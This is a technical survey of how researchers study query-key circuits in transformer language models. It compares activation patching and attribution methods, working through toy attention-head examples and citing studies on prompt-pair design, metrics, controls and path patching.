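# Isolating query-key circuits in transformer language models: patching experiments compared with attribution methods

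## Attention heads, query-key circuits and the two kinds of evidence

A transformer language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It processes every position of the text in parallel through a stack of layers. Most of this computation handles each position separately, but each layer also contains attention heads, which move information from some positions to others. A head's query-key (QK) circuit is the part of the model that determines which positions the head reads from, based on the text. For example, when a model continues "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary", certain heads at the last word read from the position of "Mary".

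Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. They study query-key (QK) circuits in two ways. In patching experiments, they swap internal vectors between two runs of the model and measure how the output changes. In attribution, they use gradients or linear algebra to calculate how much each internal part contributed, without changing the run. Both approaches start from the arithmetic of a single head.

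### From the residual stream to the attention pattern

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the transformer in terms that most later work has adopted. Each position has a residual stream, a vector that begins as the token's embedding (its entry in a learned table). Heads and feedforward blocks read the stream through linear maps and add their results back into it. The vector x_i that reaches a given head at position i is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier components at that position. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, whereas one head usually works in 64 or 128.

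From the stream the head computes three short vectors with three learned matrices:

q_i = W_Q x_i,  k_i = W_K x_i,  v_i = W_V x_i

The query q_i represents what position i looks for, the key k_i what it offers for matching, and the value v_i what it passes on to any position that reads from it. The attention score between a reading position i and a source position j is the scaled dot product of query and key:

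s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_head

where d_head is the number of dimensions of the head. The model computes a score for every j up to and including i. Softmax then turns the scores into weights:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

These weights are the attention pattern. They are positive and sum to one for each reading position. The head uses them to average the values, and a fourth matrix, W_O, maps the average back to the width of the stream:

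output_i = Σ_j a_ij W_O W_V x_j

Under softmax, the ratio of two attention weights is exp(s_ij − s_im), so the weights depend only on the gaps between scores. A gap of 1 makes one weight about 2.7 times the other, and a gap of 6 makes it about 400 times the other. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so a score of 6 is high or low only relative to the scores at the competing positions.

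Queries and keys are also, in a sense, dispensable. Substituting their definitions into the score gives

s_ij = (x_iᵀ W_QK x_j) / √d_head,  with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

(Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, treat the vectors as rows and so write the same matrix as W_Q W_Kᵀ.) Nobody would run a model this way, because the combined matrix is large and slow to multiply by. For analysis the form is convenient because it is bilinear: with the key side fixed, the score is linear in the query side, and the other way round. Since each x is a sum of component outputs, the score expands into a sum over pairs. If o_a(i) is what component a wrote at position i, then

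s_ij = (1/√d_head) Σ_a Σ_b o_a(i)ᵀ W_QK o_b(j)

Each term pairs something written at the reading position with something written at the source position.

Real architectures complicate this a little. Most models rescale the stream before it enters each head (layer normalisation), and analysts usually treat the scale factor as a constant to keep the algebra linear. Some models add bias terms. Many use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the effective W_QK changes with the distance between the two tokens. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) therefore uses a separate matrix for each head at each offset. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) instead fold the biases and rotations into the residual vectors, and prove that a single matrix per head then gives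 the correct scores, under mild assumptions about its rank.

### Where a head reads and what it writes

The output formula contains two separate parts, the weights a_ij and the product W_O W_V, which Elhage and colleagues abbreviate to W_OV. The weights determine where the head reads, and W_OV, called the head's output-value (OV) circuit, determines what it writes as a result. To justify this division, Elhage and colleagues imagined running a model twice. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second uses those patterns instead of computing new ones. In a model that has only attention layers, the second run computes a linear function of the input tokens, so all of the nonlinearity is in the choice of where to read.

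This split causes some of a model's errors. In a one-layer model, a head may read from "keep" when the current word is "in" or "at", and may raise the probability of "mind" and "bay" whenever it reads from "keep". This makes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely, but also "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". The head can't avoid these errors because its QK circuit depends only on the source and current words, and its OV circuit depends only on the source. Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this type in the weights of their one-layer models.

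In the first layer, the QK circuit consists of the embeddings and W_QK. In later layers, it also includes whatever earlier components wrote into the head's input vectors. Elhage and colleagues call this Q-composition when an earlier head's output feeds a later head's queries, and K-composition when it feeds the keys. Their main example is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again, an induction head at the second "Aunt" attends to "Sally", the token that followed the first "Aunt". It can do so because a head in the layer below has already written at "Sally" that the preceding token was "Aunt", and the induction head's key uses that information. An account of this QK circuit therefore has to include the earlier head as well as the induction head's own W_QK.

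### Why the attention pattern does not explain itself

A researcher can read an attention pattern directly, but the pattern does not explain why a head attends to one token rather than another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two examples from Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Earlier work at Anthropic had graphed how internal features influenced one another on this prompt, taking the attention patterns as given, and the graph contained a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output. The edge showed that the model answered "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". This explains little, because it leaves open why the heads read from that token and not from "visiting", and what would happen if the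 text mentioned two aunts. Similarly, when the model answered a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph traced the answer to the letter of option B but did not explain why attention had settled on B rather than A or C.

The attention score is a single number. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that a dot product conceals how the two tokens interact. A score of 6 might come from one strong match on the identity of a name, from three weaker matches on unrelated properties, or from a general preference for names regardless of the query. The attention pattern on this prompt looks the same in all three cases, but each would lead to different behaviour on the next prompt.

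The attention pattern can also mislead about which tokens matter. In the induction example, the weight falls on "Sally" because of information that a different head carried from the earlier "Aunt". A large weight does not guarantee a large effect. Elhage and colleagues noticed that when nothing in the text matches, heads often put their weight on a default token whose value vector is small, so the head has little effect.

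### Patching and attribution

Activation patching replaces an activation, meaning any internal vector or number, in one run of the model with its value from another run, and recomputes everything downstream. The altered run is the base run, and the run that supplies the replacement is the donor run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, take as their example the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". One runs the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, runs the Colosseum prompt with one saved activation in place of its own, and checks whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". A metric m puts a number on the movement. The usual choice is the logit difference, the gap between the model's unnormalised scores for the two answers. The effect of a patch is then

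m(base run with the patch) − m(base run)

The direction of the swap affects what a patching experiment can show. In noising, the experimenter puts activations from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt and looks for what breaks the behaviour. In denoising, the experimenter puts clean activations into a corrupted run and looks for what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda read noising results as evidence about which activations are necessary and denoising results as evidence about which are sufficient, and they warn that neither property implies the other. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) explains that experimenters compare a noised run with the clean run and a denoised run with the corrupted run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric or the method of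 corruption could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

Attribution methods divide a result among the parts of the model that produced it, without running an altered model. Some use the gradient of the metric with respect to an activation, which is the rate at which the metric changes as the activation changes. Multiplying the gradient by a proposed change in the activation gives a first-order estimate of the effect. Attribution patching does this with the difference between donor and base activations. Other methods rewrite a quantity as a sum. One expands the attention score over pairs of component outputs, a linear decomposition that is exact up to the handling of normalisation. QK attribution instead uses pairs of features, which are directions in activation space with an interpretable meaning. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out the resulting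 sum with its bias terms. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* expands the score over pairs of subcomponents of the weights.

For a QK circuit, patching and attribution are both used to find which information in the query and the key makes the head attend to a given position. A patch replaces some of that information and shows whether the head then attends elsewhere. Among attribution methods, a decomposition splits the attention score into contributions, and a gradient estimates the effect of a small change in that score. In February 2026, Lee and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token.

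### A toy head

A head small enough to work by hand makes the comparison concrete. It has two dimensions, and the division by √d_head is already included in the numbers. The query at the reading position is (6, 0). There are three source positions: A with key (1, 0), B with key (0, 1) and C with key (0, 0). One unit of attention to A raises the metric by 2, one unit to B lowers it by 2, and attention to C does nothing. The clean run looks like this:

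| Position | Key | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Metric per unit of weight | Contribution to metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 6 | 403.43 | 0.9951 | +2 | +1.990 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.0025 | −2 | −0.005 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 405.43 | 1 | | 1.985 |

The keys, scores and weights belong to the QK side, and the metric per unit of weight stands in for the OV side. If the head spread its attention evenly, the contributions of A and B would cancel and the metric would be 0. The entire 1.985 therefore depends on the head attending more to A than to B.

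A's score, 6 × 1 + 0 × 0, comes entirely from the first coordinate. B scores 0 because its key is nonzero only in the second coordinate, where this query is zero, while C scores 0 because its key is zero in both. A query of (0, 6) would send nearly all the attention to B and still almost none to C. The attention pattern from the clean run doesn't show this difference.

Now suppose that an extra term added 3 to all three scores. A faithful decomposition of A's score would list that term as a third of the new total of 9. But the weights would not change, because the differences between the scores would stay the same. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method has a corresponding limit, since it accounts for scores, whereas the pattern arises from competition between scores at many positions. They add that finding the inhibitory terms that matter still takes manual inspection. Franco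 and colleagues account for the competition by measuring how much a contribution changes the weight after softmax.

The clean run is also close to softmax saturation, where one weight is so near to one that small changes in the scores barely change the weights. Raising A's score from 6 to 7 increases its weight only from 0.9951 to 0.9982, and the metric from 1.985 to 1.995. Elhage and colleagues anticipated this problem for gradient methods in 2021, noting that when an induction head puts nearly all its attention on one position, the gradient on its key is small, and the token that made the match possible can receive almost no credit.

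### What a full account would answer

The toy example has only one head, so we can read from the table which head and which positions matter. In a real model, many heads may read from the same token, and only some of them affect the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest sometimes using an internal quantity as the metric instead of the output, such as the attention that a particular head pays to the correct name. This isolates the part of the model that controls that head.

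The query and key vectors also don't show which upstream components wrote them. The toy query has a 6 in its first coordinate. One earlier head may have written all of it, two may have written 3 each, or one may have written 8 and another −2. The attention weights are the same in all three cases, but removing a single component would have quite different effects.

Identifying the components that write a signal does not establish what the signal means. Franco and colleagues found this when they compared four languages on indirect object identification, the task of the John-and-Mary sentence. The models reused components across languages, but the signals those components sent (each signal being one component's output along one direction that the receiving head reads) were often specific to a language. Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe signals in a few words, and tested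 whether the descriptions fitted the contexts that drove the signal better than random ones. They counted 63 per cent of the signals as interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B, though the test is lenient, meant more to separate signal from noise than to grade the descriptions. Lee and colleagues add a caution about the labels themselves. Their method finds the directions in which a query and a key match on some property, but the researcher has to define that property beforehand. In small trained heads, the model sometimes split such a property into several independent parts or squeezed two properties into shared dimensions.

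## Choosing prompt pairs that separate the query from the key

A patch can change a run only if the patched activation differs between the donor and base runs. In the toy head, suppose the donor run has the query (0, 6) and the same three keys as the base run. Copying the donor's query into the base run gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 6. The head now attends to B, and the metric moves from 1.985 to −1.985, a change of −3.970. Copying the donor's keys instead leaves the metric unchanged, because the keys are identical.

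That zero doesn't show that the keys are irrelevant. A donor that keeps the query (6, 0) and exchanges the keys of A and B gives the opposite result, and a donor with both changes gives a different one again:

| Donor differs in | Donor query | Donor keys of A, B | Change from patching the query | Change from patching the keys | Change from patching both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | (0, 6) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | −3.970 | 0 | −3.970 |
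| Keys only | (6, 0) | (0, 1), (1, 0) | 0 | −3.970 | −3.970 |
| Query and keys | (0, 6) | (0, 1), (1, 0) | −3.970 | −3.970 | 0 |

The donor in the last row attends to A, just as the base run does, because its query and keys have changed together. Patching preserves the match only if it replaces both. Comparing only the attention patterns of the two runs would show no difference.

### Changing one property of the prompt

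For exploratory work, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend changing little between the two prompts. Changing "The Colosseum is in the city of" to "The Colosseum is in the country of" keeps the landmark and the syntax, so a patch locates the components that determine which attribute the model recalls. Patching from an Italian prompt would instead locate the components that represent the language. A patch can't detect anything that the two prompts share. For instance, a pair about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden misses any component that only registers that the answer is a country. To confirm a proposed circuit, they advise using a wide set of prompts that varies every variable in it.

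The donor prompt also partly defines the task, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. If the donor replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests how the model prefers the correct name to a random name, rather than how it produces the correct name at all. The benchmark therefore fixes each prompt's donor in advance. They add that the model should generally perform well on both prompts of a pair. GPT-2 Small correctly completes 92 per cent of the benchmark's indirect-object sentences but correctly answers only 6 per cent of its multiple-choice questions, so it has little multiple-choice behaviour to trace.

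*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) follows the narrow approach, making the smallest change that removes the cue for the answer while keeping the template, name vocabulary and number of tokens the same. How much the choice of corrupted input matters seems to depend on the task. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four ways of building the corrupted input for repeat detection in protein language models, and concluded that the choice affected the circuit's size more than its mechanism.

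### Changing only the query or only the key

Since no position attends to later ones, two prompts that are identical up to some token have identical keys before that token in every layer. Changing a token that comes after all the positions the head might attend to therefore gives a query-only pair. For example, replacing "city" with "country" later in the prompt leaves the key at "Colosseum" unchanged but can change the query at the last word.

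A pair that changes only the key is harder to build. Replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" changes the key at the landmark, but attention may also have carried information about the landmark to later positions, including the one whose query is under study. This can't happen in the first layer, where the query depends only on the word at its own position. In later layers, the experimenter has to compare the query vectors from the two runs. If they differ, the prompt pair alone doesn't isolate the key.

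In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda measured how much the choice of token matters. Using GPT-2 Small and 500 John-and-Mary indirect-object sentences, they copied the clean output of one head at a time into a corrupted run. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. An earlier study of this task identified three name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, and four S-inhibition heads, which largely determine what the name movers do.

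Using logit difference as the metric, Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which left the keys of the first clause unchanged, and detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they instead replaced the two names in the first clause with random ones and kept the second "John", they detected all three name movers and none of the S-inhibition heads. Either change alone would have missed about half of these heads. They suggest that the first change traces which name is correct or where it appears, and that the second traces where the model processes the names themselves.

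### Separating content from position

Changing one token often changes several properties at once. In "John and Mary … John" the correct answer is Mary, who is also the second name. A head's query at the last word might therefore specify the name "Mary" or the second place. Suppose we copy that query from each of three donors into the run on "John and Mary … John":

| Donor prompt | Correct name and its place | Attention if the query specifies a name | Attention if the query specifies a place |
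|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | John, first | John | John |
| Mary and John … Mary | John, second | John | Mary |
| Mary and John … John | Mary, first | Mary | John |

Only the second and third donors can separate the two accounts. With the first, which is the obvious choice, both accounts predict that the head will attend to John. Heimersheim and Nanda list the first two donors among their example corruptions. They describe the first as tracing both the value and the position of the indirect object, and the second as tracing only its value. With only two names, even these pairs can't distinguish a query for "Mary" from a query for any name other than "John". A third name in the first clause would separate these queries.

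Studies of how models look up bound entities rely on pairs of this kind. In multiple-choice questions, an option's letter corresponds to the position and its content to the name. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses one set of donors that swaps the correct letter and another that swaps the correct content.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, followed earlier work by Yang and colleagues in using a pair of prompts that have the same answer but follow different rules. Each prompt gives examples of a three-token pattern, and the model completes the last one. Under the rule ABA, the third token repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. With ordinary words, an ABA prompt might contain "moon desk moon" and end with "lamp river", so the answer is "lamp". Swapping the first two tokens everywhere gives "desk moon moon" and "river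 lamp", which follows ABB and also has the answer "lamp". If we patch a head from the ABA prompt into the ABB prompt, the answer stays "lamp" if the head carries the answer token and becomes "river" if it carries the rule.

### Aligning prompts of unequal length

Experimenters who use patching must decide which position in the donor corresponds to which position in the base run. The easiest solution is to use only single-token words, as Mueller and colleagues do for names. When lengths must differ, experimenters can match positions by role. Wessel copies activations from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with one, always between the last tokens of examples or between the ends of the prompts. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) also uses prompts of unequal length but counts positions from the start of the model's response.

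Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, divide prompts into labelled spans, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They calculate an effect for every token, add up the effects within each span, and average over the dataset. All prompts must contain the same spans in the same order, and there is no standard for a good division. The spans make results comparable between examples, but they don't specify how to copy one key vector into a two-token name.

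In models with rotary position embeddings, a key saved after its rotation keeps the angle of its old position, so if it is patched into a different position, the score reflects the wrong distance. Saving queries and keys before the rotation avoids this. Wessel's experiments don't have this problem because they patch head outputs, which are built from unrotated values.

### Token replacement, noise, means and zeros

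So far the replacement activation has come from a second prompt. Experimenters have also used zeros, the average activation over a dataset, and activations from a run whose token embeddings have random Gaussian noise added to them. In the toy head, these choices produce quite different attention patterns when we replace the query:

| Replacement | Query | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Metric |
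|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 0) | 0.995 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 1.985 |
| From the donor prompt | (0, 6) | 0.002 | 0.995 | 0.002 | −1.985 |
| Mean of base and donor | (3, 3) | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.024 | 0 |
| Zero | (0, 0) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |

The mean removes the information that distinguishes A from B and keeps what both queries have in common, a preference for A and B over C. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe this as an advantage of means and donor prompts, since both delete what varies across the dataset and preserve what is constant. Zeroing the query also removes the shared preference and spreads attention evenly, which a trained head may never do on real text. The metric is 0 in both cases, so the difference is visible only in the attention weights. Gaussian noise isn't in the table because its result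 depends on the random draw.

Zhang and Nanda compared token replacement with noise that had three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. On clean indirect-object sentences, the name movers gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. After token replacement, their attention pattern was the same, but with the two names swapped. After noise, they divided their attention between the names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads fully recovered the logit difference after token replacement (1.04), but brought it only to 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda took this as tentative evidence that noise breaks the mechanism as well as removing the information.

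Zhang and Nanda found that noise and token replacement also disagreed in other tasks, though not always in the same direction. On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the effect of the feedforward layers around layer 16. The peak was two to five times higher than with token replacement, which showed hardly any peak there. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, token replacement gave the sharper peak, by up to four times. Zhang and Nanda recommended token replacement wherever suitable tokens exist. Their models had at most 6 billion parameters, and they tested only patches from clean runs into corrupted ones.

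Later work has largely kept this recommendation. Heimersheim and Nanda reported in 2024 that noise had gone out of use, partly because a model can recover the right answer if the noise is only slightly weaker. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) gives some indirect support for matched donors. It searched for circuits in the indirect-object task while replacing everything outside the circuit, and measured how far the output departed from the full model's. This loss was 0.191 with matched counterfactual prompts, 0.264 with mean activations and 1.779 with resampled activations. Constants chosen to minimise the loss did slightly better than matched prompts, at 0.176.

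Other researchers doubt that any one method is correct for every purpose. Miller and colleagues found that a circuit's measured faithfulness (how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour) changed considerably with small changes in the ablation. No two of the seven earlier studies they surveyed had used the same combination of choices. Haklay and colleagues used means over four types of prompt for a test of gender bias, because several counterfactuals were possible and each would have recovered different components.

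### The direction of the patch

An attention score is a dot product of a query and a key, so denoising and noising a QK circuit can give different results. Suppose the query and all the keys in a corrupted toy run are (0, 0), which makes the metric 0. Restoring only the query leaves every score at 0 because the keys are still zero, and restoring only the keys fails for the same reason. An experimenter who denoises one side at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters. Noising would suggest that both matter, since putting either corrupted side into the clean run lowers the metric from 1.985 to 0.

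Heimersheim and Nanda describe this general pattern as an AND gate, where noising finds every input and denoising one input at a time finds none. The reverse happens with an OR gate, for instance when two heads can each supply the answer. Corrupting one head leaves the other working, so noising finds neither, while denoising finds both. One-sided prompt pairs avoid the AND problem within a head because the side that isn't being tested is intact in both runs.

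### What to measure

The attention score, the attention weight and the output can all serve as the metric, and they respond differently to the same patch. If we replace the toy query (6, 0) with (3, 0), A's score falls from 6 to 3, but its weight falls only from 0.995 to 0.909 and the output metric from 1.985 to 1.728. If the output metric is a logit difference and the model has only two possible answers, the log probability of the correct one falls from −0.129 to −0.163. The score shows most clearly that the match between query and key has weakened. It should be measured as the difference in score between two candidate positions, since only these differences affect the weights. The weight shows whether the head reads from a different position, and the logit difference shows whether this affects the answer.

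Among output metrics, Zhang and Nanda advised against probability. One head in the indirect-object circuit works against the correct answer, and they failed to detect it with probability after token replacement. In the corrupted run, the original correct name had a probability of only 0.03 on average, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The logit difference has no such floor, and it detected the head. For comparisons between prompts, they normalised it:

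(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A value of 0 means that the patch had no effect and 1 means that it restored the clean behaviour completely.

Mueller and colleagues still used the logit difference in 2025, and Heimersheim and Nanda also trust it most, because components such as attention heads add to the logits. A head that adds 2 to a logit does so whatever the logit's starting value, whereas the same contribution might raise the probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points. Log probability is closer to linear, but it stops rising once the model is confident, and it can't distinguish a head that favours Mary from one that favours all names. The logit difference can also mislead. On the corrupted prompt, the model usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower the wrong logit and look like a recovery. Checking the two logits separately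 exposes this.

### Controls

A large effect may come from the disturbance rather than from the information in the patch. Wessel tested for this with two controls in Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. The main experiment copies head outputs from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with one, whose single example is also the last example in the donor. One control uses a donor with the same rule but entirely different tokens. The other patches equally many randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit, at the same positions. The circuit includes induction heads, which carry the pattern forward to the last position, and retrieval heads, which fetch the answer token. Accuracy on the ABA rule, in per cent of 200 prompts, was as follows:

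| Model | No patch | Induction heads, matched donor | Induction heads, different tokens | All circuit heads, matched donor | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 | 87.5 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 94.5 | 66.5 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 | 95.5 | 30.0 |

Patching random heads lowered Gemma's accuracy and barely raised Qwen's, so the large gains in those two models are specific to the circuit. In Llama it raised accuracy by 7 points, which is about the sampling error for 200 prompts but still a reason to subtract the control before quoting an effect. Donors with different tokens separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the specific tokens. In Llama the induction heads seem to carry only the rule, since changing all the tokens did not reduce the gain. About 69 per cent of the gain remained in Gemma and about 52 per cent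 in Qwen, so in those models the patch also carried something specific to the tokens.

This control is also the best evidence that the patch doesn't simply copy the answer. A donor with different tokens has no correct answer to copy, yet it still raised Gemma from 16.5 to 54 per cent. Wessel argues that copying the answer token would have lifted Gemma to the 99 per cent it reaches with ten examples, whereas patching all the circuit heads reached 88. That is weaker evidence, because a patch of a few heads could copy an answer imperfectly.

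Controls can match the number of tokens as well as the number of heads. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* patched selected token positions and measured how far the output distribution moved towards that of the donor. The full set of positions recovered only 16.2 per cent of the difference in one model and 19.3 per cent in another, but across its experiments the selected positions recovered between 2.3 and 8.1 times as much as the same number of random ones.

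Testing hundreds of heads also produces some large effects by chance. Zhang and Nanda used a threshold of two standard deviations, but Wessel follows Yang and colleagues and uses a permutation test. The test flips the sign of each pair's effect at random, records the largest average effect of any head, and repeats this 5,000 times. A head counts as significant only if its real average effect exceeds 95 per cent of these maxima.

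Wessel patched head outputs, so the results don't show whether the rule reaches a head through its query or its key. The same controls could test this. One test would patch in queries from a donor prompt that has different tokens but keeps the relation between them. A second would patch the queries of the same number of other heads at the same position. If the first patch still moves attention to the corresponding place and the second doesn't, the query carries information about the relation, and the shift isn't a general effect of disturbing queries.

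## Patching queries, keys and attention patterns one at a time

When Wessel copied a head's output from the donor run, the patch replaced the combined result of computing where to attend and copying information from those positions. Testing a QK circuit requires separating these two steps.

At a given reading position, let a be the head's attention weights and v the values that they average. If the donor's weights differ by Δa and its values by Δv, copying the donor's output changes the output by

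Δa·v + a·Δv + Δa·Δv

Δa·v is the effect of changing the attention weights while keeping the values fixed. a·Δv is the effect of the new values under the original attention weights, and Δa·Δv is nonzero only if both change.

In the toy head, one unit of attention to A raises the metric by 2. Suppose one donor has the query (0, 6), another has a value at A that lowers the metric by 2 instead of raising it, and another has both changes:

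| Donor differs in | Δa·v | a·Δv | Δa·Δv | Change from patching the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | −3.970 | 0 | 0 | −3.970 |
| Value at A | 0 | −3.980 | 0 | −3.980 |
| Both | −3.970 | −3.980 | +3.970 | −3.980 |

Patching a head's output has almost the same effect in each case, even though the head still attends to A when only the value at A changes. When both the attention pattern and the value change, the combined effect isn't the sum of the separate effects, because the value at A hardly matters once the head attends to B.

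### Where to patch

To isolate these effects, the experimenter replaces one part of the head's calculation and keeps the others from the base run:

| Replace | Keep from the base run | What a change in the metric shows |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | Values | The head reads from different places in the two runs, and this affects the output |
| Query | Keys and values | The query carries information that redirects the head among the base run's keys |
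| Keys | Queries and values | The keys carry information that changes which positions match the base run's query |
| Values | Attention pattern | What the head copies affects the output, even if it reads from the same places |

The pattern patch gives Δa·v exactly, but it can't show whether the query or the keys caused the difference. It should replace the whole row of weights for a reading position, because replacing a single weight leaves a row that doesn't sum to one, which softmax can't produce.

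Patching keys takes more care than patching queries. The model computes the key and the value at a position from the same residual stream vector, so replacing the stream at "Mary" changes both what the head matches and what it copies. The patch has to replace the key vector and leave the value alone. But all later positions read the same key, so the patch may also change the head's behavior at other positions. To limit the effect to one reading position, the experimenter can calculate the new attention score between that position and "Mary" and replace only that score before softmax.

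Replacing a head's values can't affect that head's own attention pattern. But if the experimenter changes the values by replacing the residual stream, the keys change too, so the pattern must be frozen. Also freezing the patterns of later heads prevents the patch from changing which positions they attend to.

Two checks catch most programming errors. Replacing the query and every key it can attend to must reproduce the donor's attention pattern at that position. Replacing the values as well must reproduce the donor's output. If either check fails, the activations probably come from the wrong position or the wrong stage of the computation.

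### When the query and the keys change together

Patching only the query or only the keys can make a head appear to read from a different place in the donor run when it doesn't. With the toy donor that had the query (0, 6) and the keys for A and B swapped, each patch alone changed the metric by −3.970, but patching both together changed it by 0.

The score explains why. If the query changes by Δq and a key by Δk, the score changes by

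Δq·k + q·Δk + Δq·Δk

Here Δq is (−6, 6). The key at A changes by (−1, 1) and the key at B by (1, −1), which gives

| Position | Base score | Δq·k | q·Δk | Δq·Δk | Donor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −6 | −6 | +12 | 6 |
| B | 0 | +6 | +6 | −12 | 0 |

A query patch adds only Δq·k, which lowers A's score to 0 and raises B's to 6, so the head attends to B. A key patch adds only q·Δk and has the same result. Patching both also adds Δq·Δk, which cancels the other two terms.

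The single patches still show that the head's choice depends on information in both the query and the keys, and that this information differs between the runs. But they don't show that the donor attends to B, or that the query and the keys make separate contributions that can be added. A full result therefore includes the effects of all three patches and the interaction, which is the joint effect minus the two single effects. In this example, the interaction is 0 + 3.970 + 3.970 = 7.940.

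When the base run's query and keys are all zero, restoring one side at a time has no effect, because the terms Δq·k and q·Δk in the expansion are both zero. The entire change in the score comes from Δq·Δk.

### Path patching into a query or a key

A query patch doesn't show which earlier component wrote the information that redirected the head. Path patching tests this by changing one component's contribution only where a chosen later component receives it. Suppose the vector entering a head at the reading position is x, and an earlier component's output there is o(base) in the base run and o(donor) in the donor run. The experimenter calculates the head's query from

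x − o(base) + o(donor)

and calculates its keys and values from the original x. To test the key, one makes the same replacement at the source position and uses the result only for the key.

Patching components one at a time can understate their importance. Suppose two earlier heads each contribute (3, 0) to the toy query of (6, 0), and nothing in the donor. Patching either one lowers the metric only from 1.985 to 1.728, but patching both lowers it to 0. The heads' contributions to the score add exactly, but the softmax is saturated, so removing just one has a small effect on the metric. Experiments should therefore also patch components with similar effects as a group.

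The experimenter also has to decide what to freeze. An earlier head can influence a later query directly through the residual stream, or indirectly through components in between. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching with a procedure that takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the donor prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the base prompt and save its activations.
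3. Run the base prompt again with the sending head's output from the donor and all other heads frozen at their base outputs. Save the query that the receiving head would compute.
4. Run the base prompt once more, replacing only that query, and recompute everything after it.

Freezing the other heads in step 3 excludes routes through them. Wang and colleagues let the feedforward blocks recompute, so their "direct effect" includes routes through those blocks. The subtraction formula leaves these routes out, so the two procedures can give different results for the same pair of heads. Nothing is frozen in step 4, because the aim is to see how the changed query affects the answer.

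Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique to any set of paths. They also reversed the test by patching all the paths that are unimportant under a hypothesis and checking whether the output stays the same. They tested the standard account of induction heads this way in an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads. In this account, an induction head's query depends only on the current token, its key only on a previous-token head's output, and its value only on the token it copies.

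They replaced the other paths with activations from unrelated text and measured the change in the model's loss on each token. On their scale, 100 per cent means the loss stayed the same on every token, and 0 per cent means the account did no better than patching everything that passes through the induction heads. The account scored 48.7 per cent for the query, 53.3 per cent for the key and 64.1 per cent for the value, but only 28.2 per cent when applied to all three at once.

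Testing the inputs separately showed where the account fell short. The score for the query rose to 72.6 per cent when the hypothesis also included what first-layer heads had computed from the current token. A similar addition for the key raised its score only to 55.8 per cent. Letting the query and key use three recent tokens instead of one helped somewhat. Letting the key of one induction head depend on the token at its own position raised the score further. That head seems to attend to words that are likely to recur, whether or not the preceding text matches. With these changes, the full account scored 73.5 per cent.

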